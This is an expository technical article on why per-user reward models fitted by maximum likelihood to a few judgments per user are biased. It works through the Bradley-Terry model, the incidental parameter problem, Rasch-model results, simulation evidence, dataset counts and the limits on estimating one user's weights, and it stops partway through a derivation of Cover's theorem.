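# Bias in Per-User Reward Models Fitted to a Few Judgments from Each User

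## What is a personalized reward model, and how many judgments does each user give?

A reward model is a function that takes a prompt and a response and returns a number, higher for responses that people prefer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of responses, and the developer of a large language model fits a reward model to their choices, then trains the language model to produce responses with a high reward. Usually all users share one reward model. A personalized reward model has some parameters specific to each user, so the same response can score high for one person and low for another.

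The information about those personal parameters has to come mainly from the user's own choices, and most users make very few.

### The Bradley-Terry model

A judgment is one recorded choice by one user between two responses to the same prompt. The standard link between judgments and rewards is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Write r(x, y) for the reward of response y to prompt x. The model then sets

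P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. If two responses have equal rewards, the user picks each with probability 50%. If the rewards differ by 1, the user picks the response with the higher reward with probability 73%, and if they differ by 3, with probability 95%. The difference in rewards is the log-odds of the choice, which is the logarithm of the ratio of its probability to the probability of the opposite choice.

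Developers fit the reward by maximum likelihood, which means finding the parameters that make the recorded choices most probable. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the simplest case, in which the reward is a weighted sum of numerical features that a language model already computes from each prompt and response (4,096 of them for the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA). Fitting the weights is then an ordinary logistic regression on the differences between the features of the two responses. Liu, Shi and Sun also point out that judgments, however many are collected, can determine only differences in reward and not its absolute level, because adding ten to the reward of every response to a prompt leaves every probability the same.

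### What pooling hides

A single reward model assumes that, for a given pair of responses, every user has the same probability of preferring the first. *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) calls this assumption preference uniformity and proves that a pooled reward, if it can take any value, reproduces the share of judgments that went each way. If 70 of 100 people choose response A over response B, the fitted difference in reward is log(70/30), or about 0.85. The difference would be the same whether all 100 people leaned mildly toward A or 70 would always choose A and 30 would always choose B. One judgment from each person is not enough to distinguish these two populations.

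The misfit is also larger for the minority. If a majority of 70% prefers A with probability 0.9 and a minority of 30% prefers it with probability 0.2, the pooled probability is 0.69, which is off by 0.21 for the majority and by 0.49 for the minority. Li and colleagues prove that the minority always has the larger misfit, and that its misfit grows as the majority does. They accept the uniformity assumption for matters such as factuality and safety, where a common standard is plausible, but such a standard is less plausible for style.

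*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) is one of the better sources of evidence on how much people's preferences differ. The researchers recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries and had them talk to 21 language models, with an emphasis on values and controversial subjects. In the sample matched to the US census, even the most popular model had only a 45% chance of being a participant's first choice when it appeared beside three others. Some of that spread could arise because people ask about different things, but preferences still differed when the researchers compared near-identical prompts from different people. One cluster of these prompts, around "Does God exist?", included seven religious and seven irreligious participants.

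A pooled reward model tends to lose this information. Zhang and colleagues found in *Diverging Preferences* that Bradley-Terry reward models failed to distinguish choices that annotators made unanimously from choices that only a majority preferred.

### Shared features and personal weights

One simple model keeps what users have in common and leaves room for what they do not:

r_u(x, y) = w_u · φ_θ(x, y).

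Here φ_θ(x, y) is a list of K features of the response, computed by a neural network with parameters θ that all users share. Each user u has their own list w_u of K weights, one per feature. The dot means multiplying each feature by its weight and adding up the results. *Personalized Alignment Revisited* (Kang, 2026) treats this form as standard in the personalization literature. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane and colleagues, 2026) also uses it, with up to 20 features built from a frozen reward model.

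In an example with K = 2, the features are brevity and formality. A user asks for help with a letter to a landlord. Response A is short and casual, and scores 2 on brevity and 0 on formality. Response B is longer and more formal, and scores 1 on brevity and 2 on formality. Ana cares mostly about brevity, and Ben cares mostly about formality.

| User | Weight on brevity | Weight on formality | Reward of A | Reward of B | Probability of choosing A |
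|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2 | 0.5 | 4 | 3 | 73% |
| Ben | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 2.5 | 18% |

Both users see the same two texts, and the network computes the same features for both. Only the weights differ, and they reverse the ranking. Neither user is perfectly predictable. Ana picks the formal letter about one time in four, so a single judgment is weak evidence of Ana's taste.

Features in real systems rarely have such convenient names, although *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) gives conciseness and formality as examples of what a feature might capture. It describes a version in which each user's weights are positive and sum to one. Eldagla and colleagues drop this restriction, so one user can penalize a feature that another rewards.

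Doubling every feature and halving every weight leaves all rewards unchanged. More generally, as Eldagla and colleagues note, changing the weights can cancel any reversible mixing of the features. Judgments can therefore determine the rewards, and the range of rewards that the features make possible, but not the individual features. One has to fix a convention for scale and mixing before calling an estimate of θ right or wrong.

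### Three targets

A developer who fits this model may be after quite different things.

The shared parameters θ determine which properties of a text can affect anyone's reward. If the network computes poor features, the error affects every user, including those who join later, because every user's weights multiply the same features.

An assistant needs Ana's weights, w_u, to write letters that suit her. In the example, these weights are two numbers.

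Averages over users, such as the average reward of a response or the share of people who would choose A over B, describe a population. Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, rank language models by such an average, the utility of each model over users and tasks. A pooled fit does not estimate this kind of average. Averaged over Ana and Ben, the reward of A minus that of B is −0.25, but a single model fitted to the same large number of judgments from each gives a difference of about −0.17. Because the logistic function is curved, converting the average of their choice probabilities back into a reward difference does not give the average of their reward differences.

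Estimating one of these targets well doesn't guarantee estimating another well. For example, a platform might know precisely what share of its users like short letters and still have little idea whether Ana does.

### Bias, consistency and two kinds of "more data"

An estimator is a rule that turns data into an estimate. Its bias is the gap between the true value and the average estimate it would give over many fresh samples of data. An estimator is consistent if its estimates converge to the true value as the data grow. A biased estimator can still be consistent, such as one that always overshoots by one divided by the sample size. Using the first person's answer to estimate a population average is unbiased but not consistent, because the estimate doesn't improve as more people answer.

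The practical worry is an estimator whose bias does not shrink as data accumulate, which makes it inconsistent. Random error and the usual error bars do shrink, so a large dataset can produce a narrow interval around the wrong number.

For personalized models, "as the data grow" can mean that the number of users, U, grows or that the number of judgments from each user, n, grows, and the two have different effects. If a million new people join and each gives three judgments, Ana's record is still three judgments long. The new users' judgments can help improve the features, and they show which weights are common in the population, but increasing U alone does not make an estimate of Ana's weights converge to the truth. The estimate does converge as n grows, provided Ana judges pairs that differ in both brevity and formality.

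The maximum likelihood estimate of θ may converge to a wrong value if U grows while n stays fixed and the fit includes separate weights for every user. This can happen even though every judgment from every user bears on θ, and it has been known since Neyman and Scott (1948) as the incidental parameter problem.

It therefore matters whether a theoretical guarantee assumes more users or more judgments from each user. Kang proves that simple learning rules for the shared-feature model work well when users are diverse enough, meaning that their weights together cover every direction in the features that could change which response is best. (If nobody in the data cared about formality, the network could not learn to measure it from any number of judgments.) But Kang's main theorems assume a finite set of users while the number of rounds of feedback grows, so n grows as returning users give more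 judgments each. The theorems do not cover a platform where new people keep arriving and soon leave. Aiyer and Shao count the number of sampled combinations of user and task separately from the number of repeated comparisons within each. Their repetitions are stricter than n, since the user compares the same two models on the same task every time.

### How many judgments people give

Chatbot Arena is a public website where visitors type a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, counted 243,329 votes from 90,051 users by January 2024, an average of 2.7 per user. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, analyzed a log running to August 2024 with 1,795,852 votes under 491,867 voter identifiers, an average of 3.7 per identifier.

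Both averages overstate how many choices the typical voter makes. In the later log, 17.0% of votes are "both are bad" and 18.7% are ties, which leaves about 2.3 actual choices per voter. The most active 1% of identifiers also cast 22% of the votes on pairs of models whose versions never changed, or roughly 70 votes each, compared with 2.5 for everyone else. Even the identifiers that Chen and colleagues could follow for a month or longer, 6% of the total, averaged only about 15 votes on these pairs. The identifier comes from a network address, so people who share an office connection may be counted as one very active voter, and someone who votes from home and from work may be counted as two.

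PRISM has more judgments per person, though the number depends on what is counted. Its participants rated each response on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which the researchers recorded as a score from 1 to 100, rather than choosing between two responses. In each conversation, participants scored up to four responses from different models to their opening prompt, then two responses per turn from the model they had rated highest. Kirk and colleagues report 8,011 conversations, 27,172 turns and 68,371 scored responses. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, could extract records for 1,396 participants and kept the 1,394 with at least six scores. Dividing the 68,371 scores by 1,396 participants gives about 49 each.

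Researchers still have to convert the scores into pairwise judgments. Raj trained a reward model on 26,876 preference pairs from 1,391 people, about 19 each and close to one pair per turn. Taking every possible pair from each opening turn, six from four responses, would give at most about 48 per person. The extra pairs add less information than their number suggests, because all six come from the same four scores. Later turns are also weak evidence, because both responses come from one model, and Kirk and colleagues found them more alike and their scores closer together than in opening turns.

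MultiPref, by contrast, has many judgments from each annotator. According to *ResponseRank* (2025), its makers collected four annotations for every pair of responses, two from people with a graduate degree in the relevant field and two from crowdworkers. Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, count 30,847 judgments from 227 annotators after excluding ties, or about 136 each. Anthropic's HH, an older dataset, has far more data per person, with 338,704 conversations from 143 people in a table by Chiang and colleagues.

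| Dataset | Users (U) | Votes, judgments or conversations | Average per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, to January 2024 | 90,051 | 243,329 | 2.7 |
| Chatbot Arena, to August 2024 | 491,867 | 1,795,852 | 3.7 |
| PRISM, as preference pairs | 1,391 | 26,876 | 19 |
| MultiPref, without ties | 227 | 30,847 | 136 |
| Anthropic HH | 143 | 338,704 | about 2,400 |

High counts can also result from selection. Eldagla and colleagues worked with a median of 225 pairs per user from Community Alignment, a dataset with 15,000 participants, but only after discarding everyone with fewer than 50 usable pairs and drawing 200 users from the rest. Such a filter can exclude much of a dataset. The personalization method in *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025) could use 25,878 of 43,532 training entries from PRISM, and only 4,169 of 23,025 from Chatbot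 Arena. The remaining entries belonged to users with too little data.

These counts are more informative when compared with the number of weights per person. Eldagla and colleagues tuned their model at K = 8, which means eight weights per person. At that size, Raj's version of PRISM has between two and three judgments per weight, while the January 2024 Arena data have one vote for every three weights. By August 2024 the number of Arena voters had risen more than fivefold, but the average voter had cast only one more vote, so the ratio changed little.

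## Why does maximum likelihood fail with many users and few judgments from each?

Maximum likelihood estimates normally approach the true values as data accumulate, because the number of unknowns stays the same while the evidence about each one grows. In a personalized reward model, each new user adds n judgments but also K weights to estimate. When all these weights are free unknowns fitted together with the shared parameters θ, econometricians call the procedure fixed-effects estimation, and psychometricians, who study tests and questionnaires, call it joint maximum likelihood.

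### Neyman and Scott's example

Jerzy Neyman and Elizabeth Scott showed in 1948 how such a fit can fail, using an example that needs only averages. Suppose that each of U users scores the same response n times. The scores of user u vary around that user's own mean, α_u, with a variance s² that is the shared parameter, the same for every user. Neyman and Scott called the means incidental parameters, since each new user adds one.

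Maximum likelihood sets each α_u to the average of that user's scores, and s² to the average squared distance between the scores and those averages. If a user gives scores of 60 and 70, the fitted mean is 65, each score is 5 away, and the user contributes 25 to the estimate of s². In general, two scores y₁ and y₂ contribute (y₁ − y₂)²/4. The difference between a user's two independent scores has variance 2s², so the average contribution is s²/2. With two scores per user, the estimate therefore approaches half the true variance as the number of users grows.

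*Understanding Bias in Nonlinear Panel Models* (Arellano and Hahn, 2005) shows that with n scores from each user, the estimate converges to (n − 1)/n times the true variance, s². The bias is therefore −s²/n, which does not depend on the number of users, U.

Let e_u be the error in user u's fitted mean. The average squared distance of a user's scores is smaller by exactly e_u² when measured from their own average instead of the true mean, so these errors lower the estimate of s². The errors are positive for some users and negative for others, so they would cancel in an average of all the means, but their squares cannot cancel. As the number of users grows, the average of e_u² approaches s²/n, and the estimate of s² remains too low by that amount.

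Estimating each user's mean from one set of scores and the variance from another changes the sign of the bias but does not remove it, as Bonhomme, Jochmans and Weidner (2026) show in *A Neyman-Orthogonalization Approach to the Incidental Parameter Problem in Likelihood Models*. The estimated variance is then too high by the mean squared error of the fitted means.

Dividing by n − 1 instead of n removes the bias in this example, but the result is less general than people sometimes assume. Greene (2004), in *The behaviour of the maximum likelihood estimator of limited dependent variable models*, points out that Neyman and Scott found the factor (n − 1)/n as a side result in one narrow model, and gave no general results on the bias when n is small. The bias for choices between two responses has to be calculated separately.

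### Two judgments from each user

The smallest case with preferences has one personal weight (K = 1), one shared coefficient and two judgments per user. Each user judges two letters to a landlord and two letters to a bank. In both pairs one letter is formal and the other casual, with the same gap of one unit in formality. The letters to the landlord are equally clear, but the formal letter to the bank is one unit clearer than the casual one. User u has a personal taste for formality, α_u, while everyone values clarity equally, with a shared coefficient β. Under the Bradley-Terry model,

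P(formal letter to the landlord) = σ(α_u)

P(formal letter to the bank) = σ(α_u + β).

For any candidate value of β, the fit chooses the α_u that makes the user's two choices most probable. There are four possible records.

| Choice for the landlord | Choice for the bank | Fitted α_u | Probability of the record at the fitted α_u |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal | Formal | +∞ | 1 |
| Casual | Casual | −∞ | 1 |
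| Casual | Formal | −β/2 | σ(β/2)² |
| Formal | Casual | −β/2 | σ(−β/2)² |

If a user picks the formal letter both times, raising α_u pushes the probability of both choices toward 1, whatever β is. The user's fitted taste is therefore infinite, and the user contributes nothing to the estimate of β. The same is true of a user who picks the casual letter both times, except that the fitted taste is negative infinity.

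All the information about β therefore comes from users who switch. A user who picks the casual letter for the landlord and the formal one for the bank has a record with probability σ(−α_u)σ(α_u + β). The slope of its logarithm with respect to α_u is σ(−α_u − β) − σ(α_u), which is zero when α_u = −β/2. The opposite record gives the same value. At that value, the fitted probability of choosing the formal letter is as far below 50% for the landlord as it is above 50% for the bank.

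Let M₊ be the number of users who chose casual for the landlord and formal for the bank, and M₋ the number who did the reverse. After inserting the fitted tastes, the log-likelihood is

2M₊ log σ(β/2) + 2M₋ log σ(−β/2),

and it is highest where σ(β̂/2) = M₊/(M₊ + M₋).

It remains to find what this share converges to as users join. For a user with taste α_u, the odds of the M₊ record against the M₋ record are

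[σ(−α_u)σ(α_u + β)] / [σ(α_u)σ(−α_u − β)] = e^(−α_u) · e^(α_u + β) = e^β.

The taste cancels, so a user who switches does so toward the clearer letter with probability σ(β), whatever their taste. Some corrected estimators use this cancellation. The share M₊/(M₊ + M₋) therefore converges to σ(β). In the limit, the fitted β̂ satisfies σ(β̂/2) = σ(β), so β̂ converges to 2β.

With β = 1 and a million users who are all indifferent to formality (α_u = 0), about half pick the same side twice. Of the rest, about 365,500 switch toward the clearer letter and 134,500 switch away from it, so β̂ = 2 log(365,500/134,500), or 2.0. The fitted coefficient implies that a user indifferent to formality picks the clearer letter to the bank with probability 88%, but the true probability is 73%. The doubling comes from estimating a separate taste for each user, even though these users all have the same taste, and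 it would be just as large if their tastes varied widely.

The error arises because the log-likelihood counts each switching user twice, as if the two choices were independent pieces of evidence. But once we know that a user switched, the choice for the landlord determines the choice for the bank, so there is only one piece of evidence. The double counting also makes the reported standard error too small by a factor of √2. If 10,000 users without a taste for formality make these choices, the usual 95% confidence interval for β runs from about 1.91 to 2.09, and more users would only narrow it around 2.

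An error in a shared coefficient can reverse predictions for individuals. For example, a new user with α_u = −1.5 picks the formal letter to the bank with probability 38% at the true β = 1. With β̂ = 2, the model predicts 62%, even if the user's taste α_u is known exactly. An assistant that relied on this prediction would write the formal letter, which the user is less likely to pick.

### The same model in test theory

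Psychometricians know this calculation from the Rasch model, in which person u answers question j correctly with probability σ(α_u − b_j), where α_u is the person's ability and b_j is the question's difficulty. A test with two questions is mathematically the same as the letter example, with β as the difference between the two difficulties. The abilities are the incidental parameters, and test designers want to estimate the difficulties.

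According to Skrondal and Rabe-Hesketh (2022), in *The Role of Conditional Likelihoods in Latent Variable Modeling*, Erling Andersen derived the limit of 2β for two questions in 1973. Longer tests also produce biased estimates, but the bias is smaller. Ghosh (1995), in *Inconsistent maximum likelihood estimators for the Rasch model*, proved that joint maximum likelihood is inconsistent for a test of any fixed length as the number of people grows. For n questions, Skrondal and Rabe-Hesketh give the bias as approximately β/(n − 1), so the estimate converges to about n/(n − 1) times the true value, an overestimate of 50% with three questions, 25% with five and 11% with ten. The formula is exact only for two questions. Haberman (2008), in *Asymptotic Limits of Item Parameters in Joint Maximum-Likelihood Estimation for the Rasch Model*, developed methods for computing the limit exactly.

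*On the Relationships Between Sum Score Based Estimation and Joint Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, by del Pino, San Martín and colleagues, gives another explanation of the bias. Joint maximum likelihood gives the same estimated ability to everyone with the same number of correct answers. Its estimates are identical to those of a simpler model that groups people by total score and assigns one ability to each group. But people with the same score differ in ability, and people of equal ability get different scores by luck. The simpler model ignores this misclassification. In the letter example, everyone who picked the formal letter once gets the same fitted taste, −β̂/2, whether they are nearly neutral or strongly dislike formality and happened to pick it once. Del Pino and colleagues prefer to attribute the inconsistency to the false assumption that everyone in a group has the same ability,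 rather than to the presence of incidental parameters. Both explanations concern the same estimates, and under either one longer records should help, because total scores then misclassify fewer people.

### How the bias depends on n and K

Outside such simple models there is usually no exact formula for the limit. Let θ_n be the value to which the estimate of θ converges when U grows and n stays fixed, and θ₀ the true value. For models with a smooth likelihood, Arellano and Hahn give the expansion

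θ_n = θ₀ + B/n + O(1/n²),

where B depends on the model and on the population of users but not on n, and O(1/n²) stands for a remainder that shrinks at least as fast as 1/n². In Neyman and Scott's example B = −s² and the remainder is zero.

The expansion follows from how errors in the user estimates enter the equation for θ. Let e_u be the error in user u's estimated parameter, with a typical size proportional to 1/√n. Maximum likelihood finds the θ at which the slope of the log-likelihood, summed over users, is zero. Expanding this slope around the true user parameters gives a term proportional to e_u and a term proportional to e_u². The squared term has an average of order 1/n because of the model's curvature. The term in e_u also has an average of order 1/n, rather than zero, because its multiplier depends on the same judgments as e_u and is correlated with it. Adding users does not reduce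 either average.

The remainder matters when n is very small. If the Rasch limit is βn/(n − 1), then B = β. Without the remainder, the expansion gives 1.5β at n = 2, where the true limit is 2β, and 1.10β at n = 10, where the true limit is 1.11β. A correction based on B/n alone can remove 90% of the bias with ten judgments per user but only half with two.

For models with more parameters per user, Fernández-Val and Weidner (2017), in *Fixed Effect Estimation of Large T Panel Data Models*, offer a rule of thumb: the bias is of the order of the number of estimated parameters divided by the number of observations. In their derivation, each estimated parameter adds its own term to the bias of every other, and each term is inversely proportional to the total sample size. A reward model with K weights per user and d shared parameters has UK + d parameters and Un judgments, so the ratio is

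(UK + d)/(Un) = K/n + d/(Un).

As the number of users grows, the second term goes to zero but K/n does not change. In the letter example, K/n is 1/2 but the relative bias is 100%, so the rule describes how the bias scales but does not give its size.

With eight weights per user, K/n is about 0.06 for MultiPref but about 3 for the January 2024 votes from Chatbot Arena, where the rule fails. When a user has no more judgments than weights, some setting of the weights will normally fit all their choices perfectly, whatever features the network computes. Like the users who chose the same side twice in the letter example, these users contribute nothing to a fixed-effects estimate of θ, so only voters with more than eight votes would affect it.

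These figures extrapolate from econometrics. Fernández-Val and Weidner analyzed models with a few shared coefficients, whereas θ in a reward model can be the parameters of a large network. But Arellano and Hahn say that their analysis extends to several parameters per individual, and the logistic link is the same. Together, these points give good reason to expect a bias that grows with K/n, but the constant for any particular reward model is unknown.

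### Greene's simulations

Greene measured the bias for records of 2 to 20 observations by generating artificial data with known coefficients. In the notation used here, the log-odds of user u's choice i were

α_u + βx_ui + δd_ui,

with β and δ both equal to 1. The variable x followed a standard normal distribution, and d was 0 or 1 and correlated with x at about 0.7. Greene made the user parameters α_u depend partly on the user's average x, so that they correlated with x at about 0.4. In the probit model, a close relative of the logit model, the normal distribution takes the place of the logistic function. Greene fitted both to 200 simulated datasets at each setting, with 100, 500 or 1,000 users. The table gives the average estimates for 1,000 users, and its last column adds the Rasch approximation n/(n − 1) for comparison.

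| n | Logit, β | Logit, δ | Probit, β | Probit, δ | n/(n − 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.02 | 2.03 | 2.08 | 1.94 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 1.70 | 1.67 | 1.82 | 1.78 | 1.50 |
| 5 | 1.38 | 1.32 | 1.59 | 1.41 | 1.25 |
| 8 | 1.22 | 1.16 | 1.33 | 1.24 | 1.14 |
| 10 | 1.16 | 1.14 | 1.25 | 1.17 | 1.11 |
| 20 | 1.07 | 1.06 | 1.11 | 1.07 | 1.05 |

Every estimate is too high. At n = 2 the estimated logit coefficients are almost exactly double their true values, as the derivation predicts, although Greene's model has two shared coefficients and continuous data. For longer records the bias is somewhat larger than the Rasch approximation. Increasing the number of users from 100 to 1,000 did not reduce it.

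In 1981 James Heckman simulated a probit model with 100 individuals and eight observations each, and reported estimates only about 10% too low (0.90 to 0.93 for a true coefficient of 1). Many researchers concluded that eight observations were enough. Greene repeated Heckman's design with 100 simulated datasets instead of 25 and got estimates of 1.23 to 1.24, more than 20% too high.

The standard errors were also too small. With eight observations per individual, those from the logit fit were 12% smaller than the actual spread of the estimates for β and 14% smaller for δ. This is a weaker form of the double counting in the letter example. A researcher who tests whether a coefficient differs from zero divides an estimate that is too large by a standard error that is too small, and so finds significance too often.

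Leaving out the user parameters is not always worse than estimating them. In the probit model with n = 3, a pooled fit gave 0.95 for β and 0.66 for δ, while the fixed-effects fit gave 1.87 and 1.77. The comparison was less clear at n = 8, where the pooled fit gave 0.80 and 0.60 and the fixed-effects fit gave 1.33 and 1.24. Greene also tried random-effects estimation, which treats the user parameters as draws from a population distribution. It did worst, with 0.42 and 2.63 at n = 3. But the version Greene used assumes that a user's parameter is unrelated to x and d, and the simulated data violated that assumption by design.

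The bias does not always make effects look larger. Greene found inflated coefficients in all the discrete choice models, but the coefficients were too small in a regression on truncated data. In a duration model, β was too small and δ too large. In the tobit model, where the outcome cannot fall below zero, the coefficients were almost unbiased and the error appeared in the estimated variance. A network that learns its features from judgments does not closely resemble any of these models, so there is no general guarantee about which features it would overstate.

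### When the problem fades

Some models avoid this bias in the slopes because of their mathematical form. If the outcome is a number with normally distributed noise and each user has their own intercept, one can subtract each user's averages from the data and estimate the shared slopes from what is left. Skrondal and Rabe-Hesketh note that the likelihood then splits into one factor with the slopes and another with the user parameters, and that the same happens for counts in a Poisson model. In both cases maximum likelihood finds the right slopes even if n is 2, although the variance in the normal model remains biased, as in Neyman and Scott's example. The logistic likelihood of pairwise choices does not split in this way.

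The other solution is for n to grow along with U. Shelby Haberman proved in 1977 that joint maximum likelihood is consistent for the Rasch model if the numbers of people and questions both grow at a suitable rate and everyone answers every question. This matters in practice because joint maximum likelihood avoids the integrals over the population that make the main alternative slow, especially with many parameters per person (*Item Response Theory*, 2021). Chen, Li and Zhang proved a form of consistency for a constrained version in which each person has several parameters and many answers are missing (*Joint Maximum Likelihood Estimation for High-dimensional Exploratory Item Factor Analysis*, 2017). Their model is more similar than the Rasch model to a reward model with K weights per user.

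People on a chatbot platform judge only a tiny fraction of all possible pairs. *Maximum likelihood estimation in the sparse Rasch model* (Peng, Qu and colleagues, 2025) studies the similar case of tests in which each person answers a small random selection of the questions. It proves that if the number of questions grows in proportion to the number of people, the largest squared error of any ability or difficulty is at most a constant times (log U)/n, where n is now the average number of answers per person. For this bound to shrink to zero, n has to grow faster than the logarithm of U.

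That is a mild requirement by the standards of statistical theory. The natural logarithm is 6.9 for a thousand people and 13.8 for a million, so a thousandfold increase in users requires only about twice as many answers from each. But the number of answers per user must still increase, and the constant in the bound could be large. Chatbot Arena had 3.7 votes per voter identifier in August 2024, when the logarithm of the number of identifiers was 13.1. The average need not rise as a platform grows, and an influx of casual visitors can lower it.

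### Why confidence intervals can stay off-centre

Even a consistent estimator can come with misleading confidence intervals. The standard error of a shared parameter is proportional to 1/√(Un), because all the judgments bear on it. The bias is about B/n. Dividing the bias by the standard error gives a multiple of

B√(U/n).

If n grows as fast as U, this ratio stays the same. With 100 users and 100 judgments from each, both the bias and the standard error are of order 1/100. With 10,000 users and 10,000 judgments from each, both are of order 1/10,000. The estimate is far more accurate, but the interval has narrowed in proportion to the bias, so it is as far off-centre relative to its width as before. Arellano and Hahn state that if U/n converges to a constant ρ, then √(Un)(θ̂ − θ₀) converges to a normal distribution with mean B√ρ instead of zero.

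Fernández-Val and Weidner calculate that, with a bias of one standard error, an interval meant to contain the true value 95% of the time contains it less than 83% of the time. By the same calculation, a bias of two standard errors lowers the figure to 48%.

*Bias and Consistency in Three-way Gravity Models* (2019), a paper on economists' models of trade between countries, calls this version of the problem more benign than Neyman and Scott's because the estimates converge to the truth. It still leads to invalid tests. The intervals are centred correctly only if U/n converges to zero, which requires far more judgments from each user than there are users. Bonhomme and colleagues consider this condition unrealistic for most economic data on individuals.

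It is unrealistic for most preference data too. The factor √(U/n) is about 8.6 for the PRISM preference pairs and 1.3 for MultiPref. Of the datasets compared earlier, only Anthropic's HH has a factor well below 1. Recruiting ten times as many people for PRISM, with the same number of judgments from each, would raise its factor to about 27. The bias would be no larger, but the interval around the biased estimate would be less than a third as wide.

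## Can one user's reward be recovered from a handful of judgments?

The doubling of β in the letter example was an error in a parameter that all users share. Estimating one user's weights w_u is a separate problem. When a user has given only a few judgments, as Ana gave three, no method can make the estimate of w_u converge to the truth by adding other users, even if the developer knows the shared parameters θ exactly.

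### Why other users cannot fill the gap

In a simple example, a user has a single weight w, a taste for brevity, and judges five pairs in which one response is one unit briefer than the other. The user picks the briefer response in each pair with probability σ(w). The developer also knows that w is 0.5 for half the population and 1.5 for the other half. Users with w = 0.5 pick the briefer response 62% of the time, and users with w = 1.5 pick it 82% of the time.

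The best rule is to guess w = 1.5 for anyone who picks the briefer response at least four times out of five, and 0.5 for everyone else. This rule is wrong for 38% of the users with w = 0.5 and 23% of those with w = 1.5, or 30% overall. Other people's judgments can reveal only the features, the two possible weights and the even split between them, all of which are already known here. Adding a million more users would leave the error rate at 30%, because their choices don't show which of the two weights a given user has.

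The same is true when the weights w can take any value. Five binary judgments have only 32 possible outcomes, and each outcome has a nonzero probability under every finite w, so no outcome can rule out a wrong value.

### How much one judgment can tell

Let x be the difference in brevity between the two responses, p the probability that the user picks the briefer one, and y equal to 1 if the user does so and 0 otherwise. The slope of the log-likelihood with respect to w, the weight on brevity, is x(y − p). The variance of this slope, x²p(1 − p), is the Fisher information in the judgment. When x = 1, the information is largest at p = 1/2, where it equals 1/4.

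Information from independent judgments adds up. By the Cramér-Rao inequality, the variance of an unbiased estimate is at least one divided by the total information. With n judgments on unit differences, the standard error is therefore at least 2/√n.

| Judgments (n) | Smallest standard error, in log-odds | 95% range for a user who seems indifferent |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.89 | 15% to 85% |
| 20 | 0.45 | 29% to 71% |
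| 100 | 0.20 | 40% to 60% |

The last column converts the interval for w into the probability of picking the briefer response. After five judgments, a user who seems neutral could still have a strong taste in either direction. For users with clear tastes, each judgment carries less information. If p is 0.8, the information per judgment is 0.16 and the smallest standard error at n = 5 rises to 1.12.

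These figures are benchmarks, because no estimator of w is exactly unbiased here. The average of any estimator is a polynomial in p, and the log-odds of p is not. A biased estimator can have a smaller typical error, and the usual way to get one is to shrink estimates toward the population mean. But no rule, biased or not, can have an error rate below 30% in the example with two possible weights.

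The direction of a strong taste is much easier to find than its size. A user with p = 0.8 has a 94% chance of picking the briefer response in most of five judgments, compared with 72% for a user with p = 0.62.

A platform could also choose more informative pairs. For a user with w = 1, a pair that differs in brevity by 2.4 units gives 0.44 units of information, compared with 0.20 for a pair that differs by one unit. Larger differences than 2.4 give less information because the user's choice becomes too predictable. The best difference depends on w, which the platform doesn't know in advance.

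Errors in the K weights add up, so if the feature differences are uncorrelated and each has a typical size of one unit, the standard error of the predicted log-odds for a typical new pair is at least 2√(K/n). With eight weights and the 19 preference pairs per person in PRISM, this lower bound is 1.3, and an error of that size would turn a true probability of 50% into a prediction of 79%. With the 136 judgments per annotator in MultiPref, the bound is 0.49.

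### When the estimate is infinite

Maximum likelihood also gives an infinite estimate for any user whose answers are all the same, as in the letter example, and this is more likely in short records. A user who picks the briefer response with probability 0.8 has a 0.8⁵ + 0.2⁵, or about 33%, chance of giving the same answer in all five judgments. The chance falls to 11% with ten judgments and 1% with twenty.

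Throwing out the infinite estimates creates a different error, because the discarded records are mostly those that indicate a strong taste. This user's true w is log 4, or 1.39, but the finite estimates average only 0.92.

With several weights, separation can occur even when the user's answers are not all identical. It occurs when some setting of the weights gives the chosen response the higher reward in every judgment. Multiplying all those weights by ten fits the choices even better, so there is no best finite setting. *Jeffreys-prior penalty, finiteness and shrinkage in binomial-response generalized linear models* (Kosmidis and Firth, 2018) cites a theorem by Albert and Anderson (1984) that at least one estimated weight is infinite exactly when the data are separated, including the borderline case in which the two responses in some judgments receive equal rewards.

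Software may not warn that an estimate has diverged. Kosmidis and Firth fitted a Bradley-Terry model to 262 basketball games. The Philadelphia 76ers had lost all 17 of theirs, and a standard routine estimated their strength relative to the San Antonio Spurs as −19.24, with a standard error of 844.97 and no warning. Taken at face value, these numbers give no evidence that the 76ers were worse than the Spurs, who had won 13 of 17. Individual annotators' parameters can also diverge in language-model training, for instance in BA-DPO.

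### Why separation is near certain when K is close to n

In 1965, Thomas Cover published a formula for how many labelings of n points a linear rule can reproduce without error. For preferences, each point is the list of K feature differences in one judgment, and the label is the user's choice.

Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, derives the formula by adding one point at a time. Let C(n, K) be the number of separable records among the 2ⁿ possible ones. If some weights fit the first n choices, they also fit one of the two answers to a new judgment. Both answers are possible if weights that fit the old choices can make the user exactly indifferent between the two new responses, and that condition uses up one weight. Hence

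C(n + 1, K) = C(n, K) + C(n, K − 1),

and the solution is

C(n, K) = 2 · [ (n−1 choose 0) + (n−1 choose 1) + … + (n−1 choose K−1) ].

The derivation assumes that no K or fewer of the points are linearly dependent. If the user chooses by tossing a coin, every record is equally likely and the probability of separation is C(n, K)/2ⁿ. Cover and Efron, in *Geometrical Probability and Random Points on a Hypersphere*, credit this probabilistic version to Wendel. It equals 1 when n is at most K, and exactly one half when n = 2K. For eight weights the formula gives these values:

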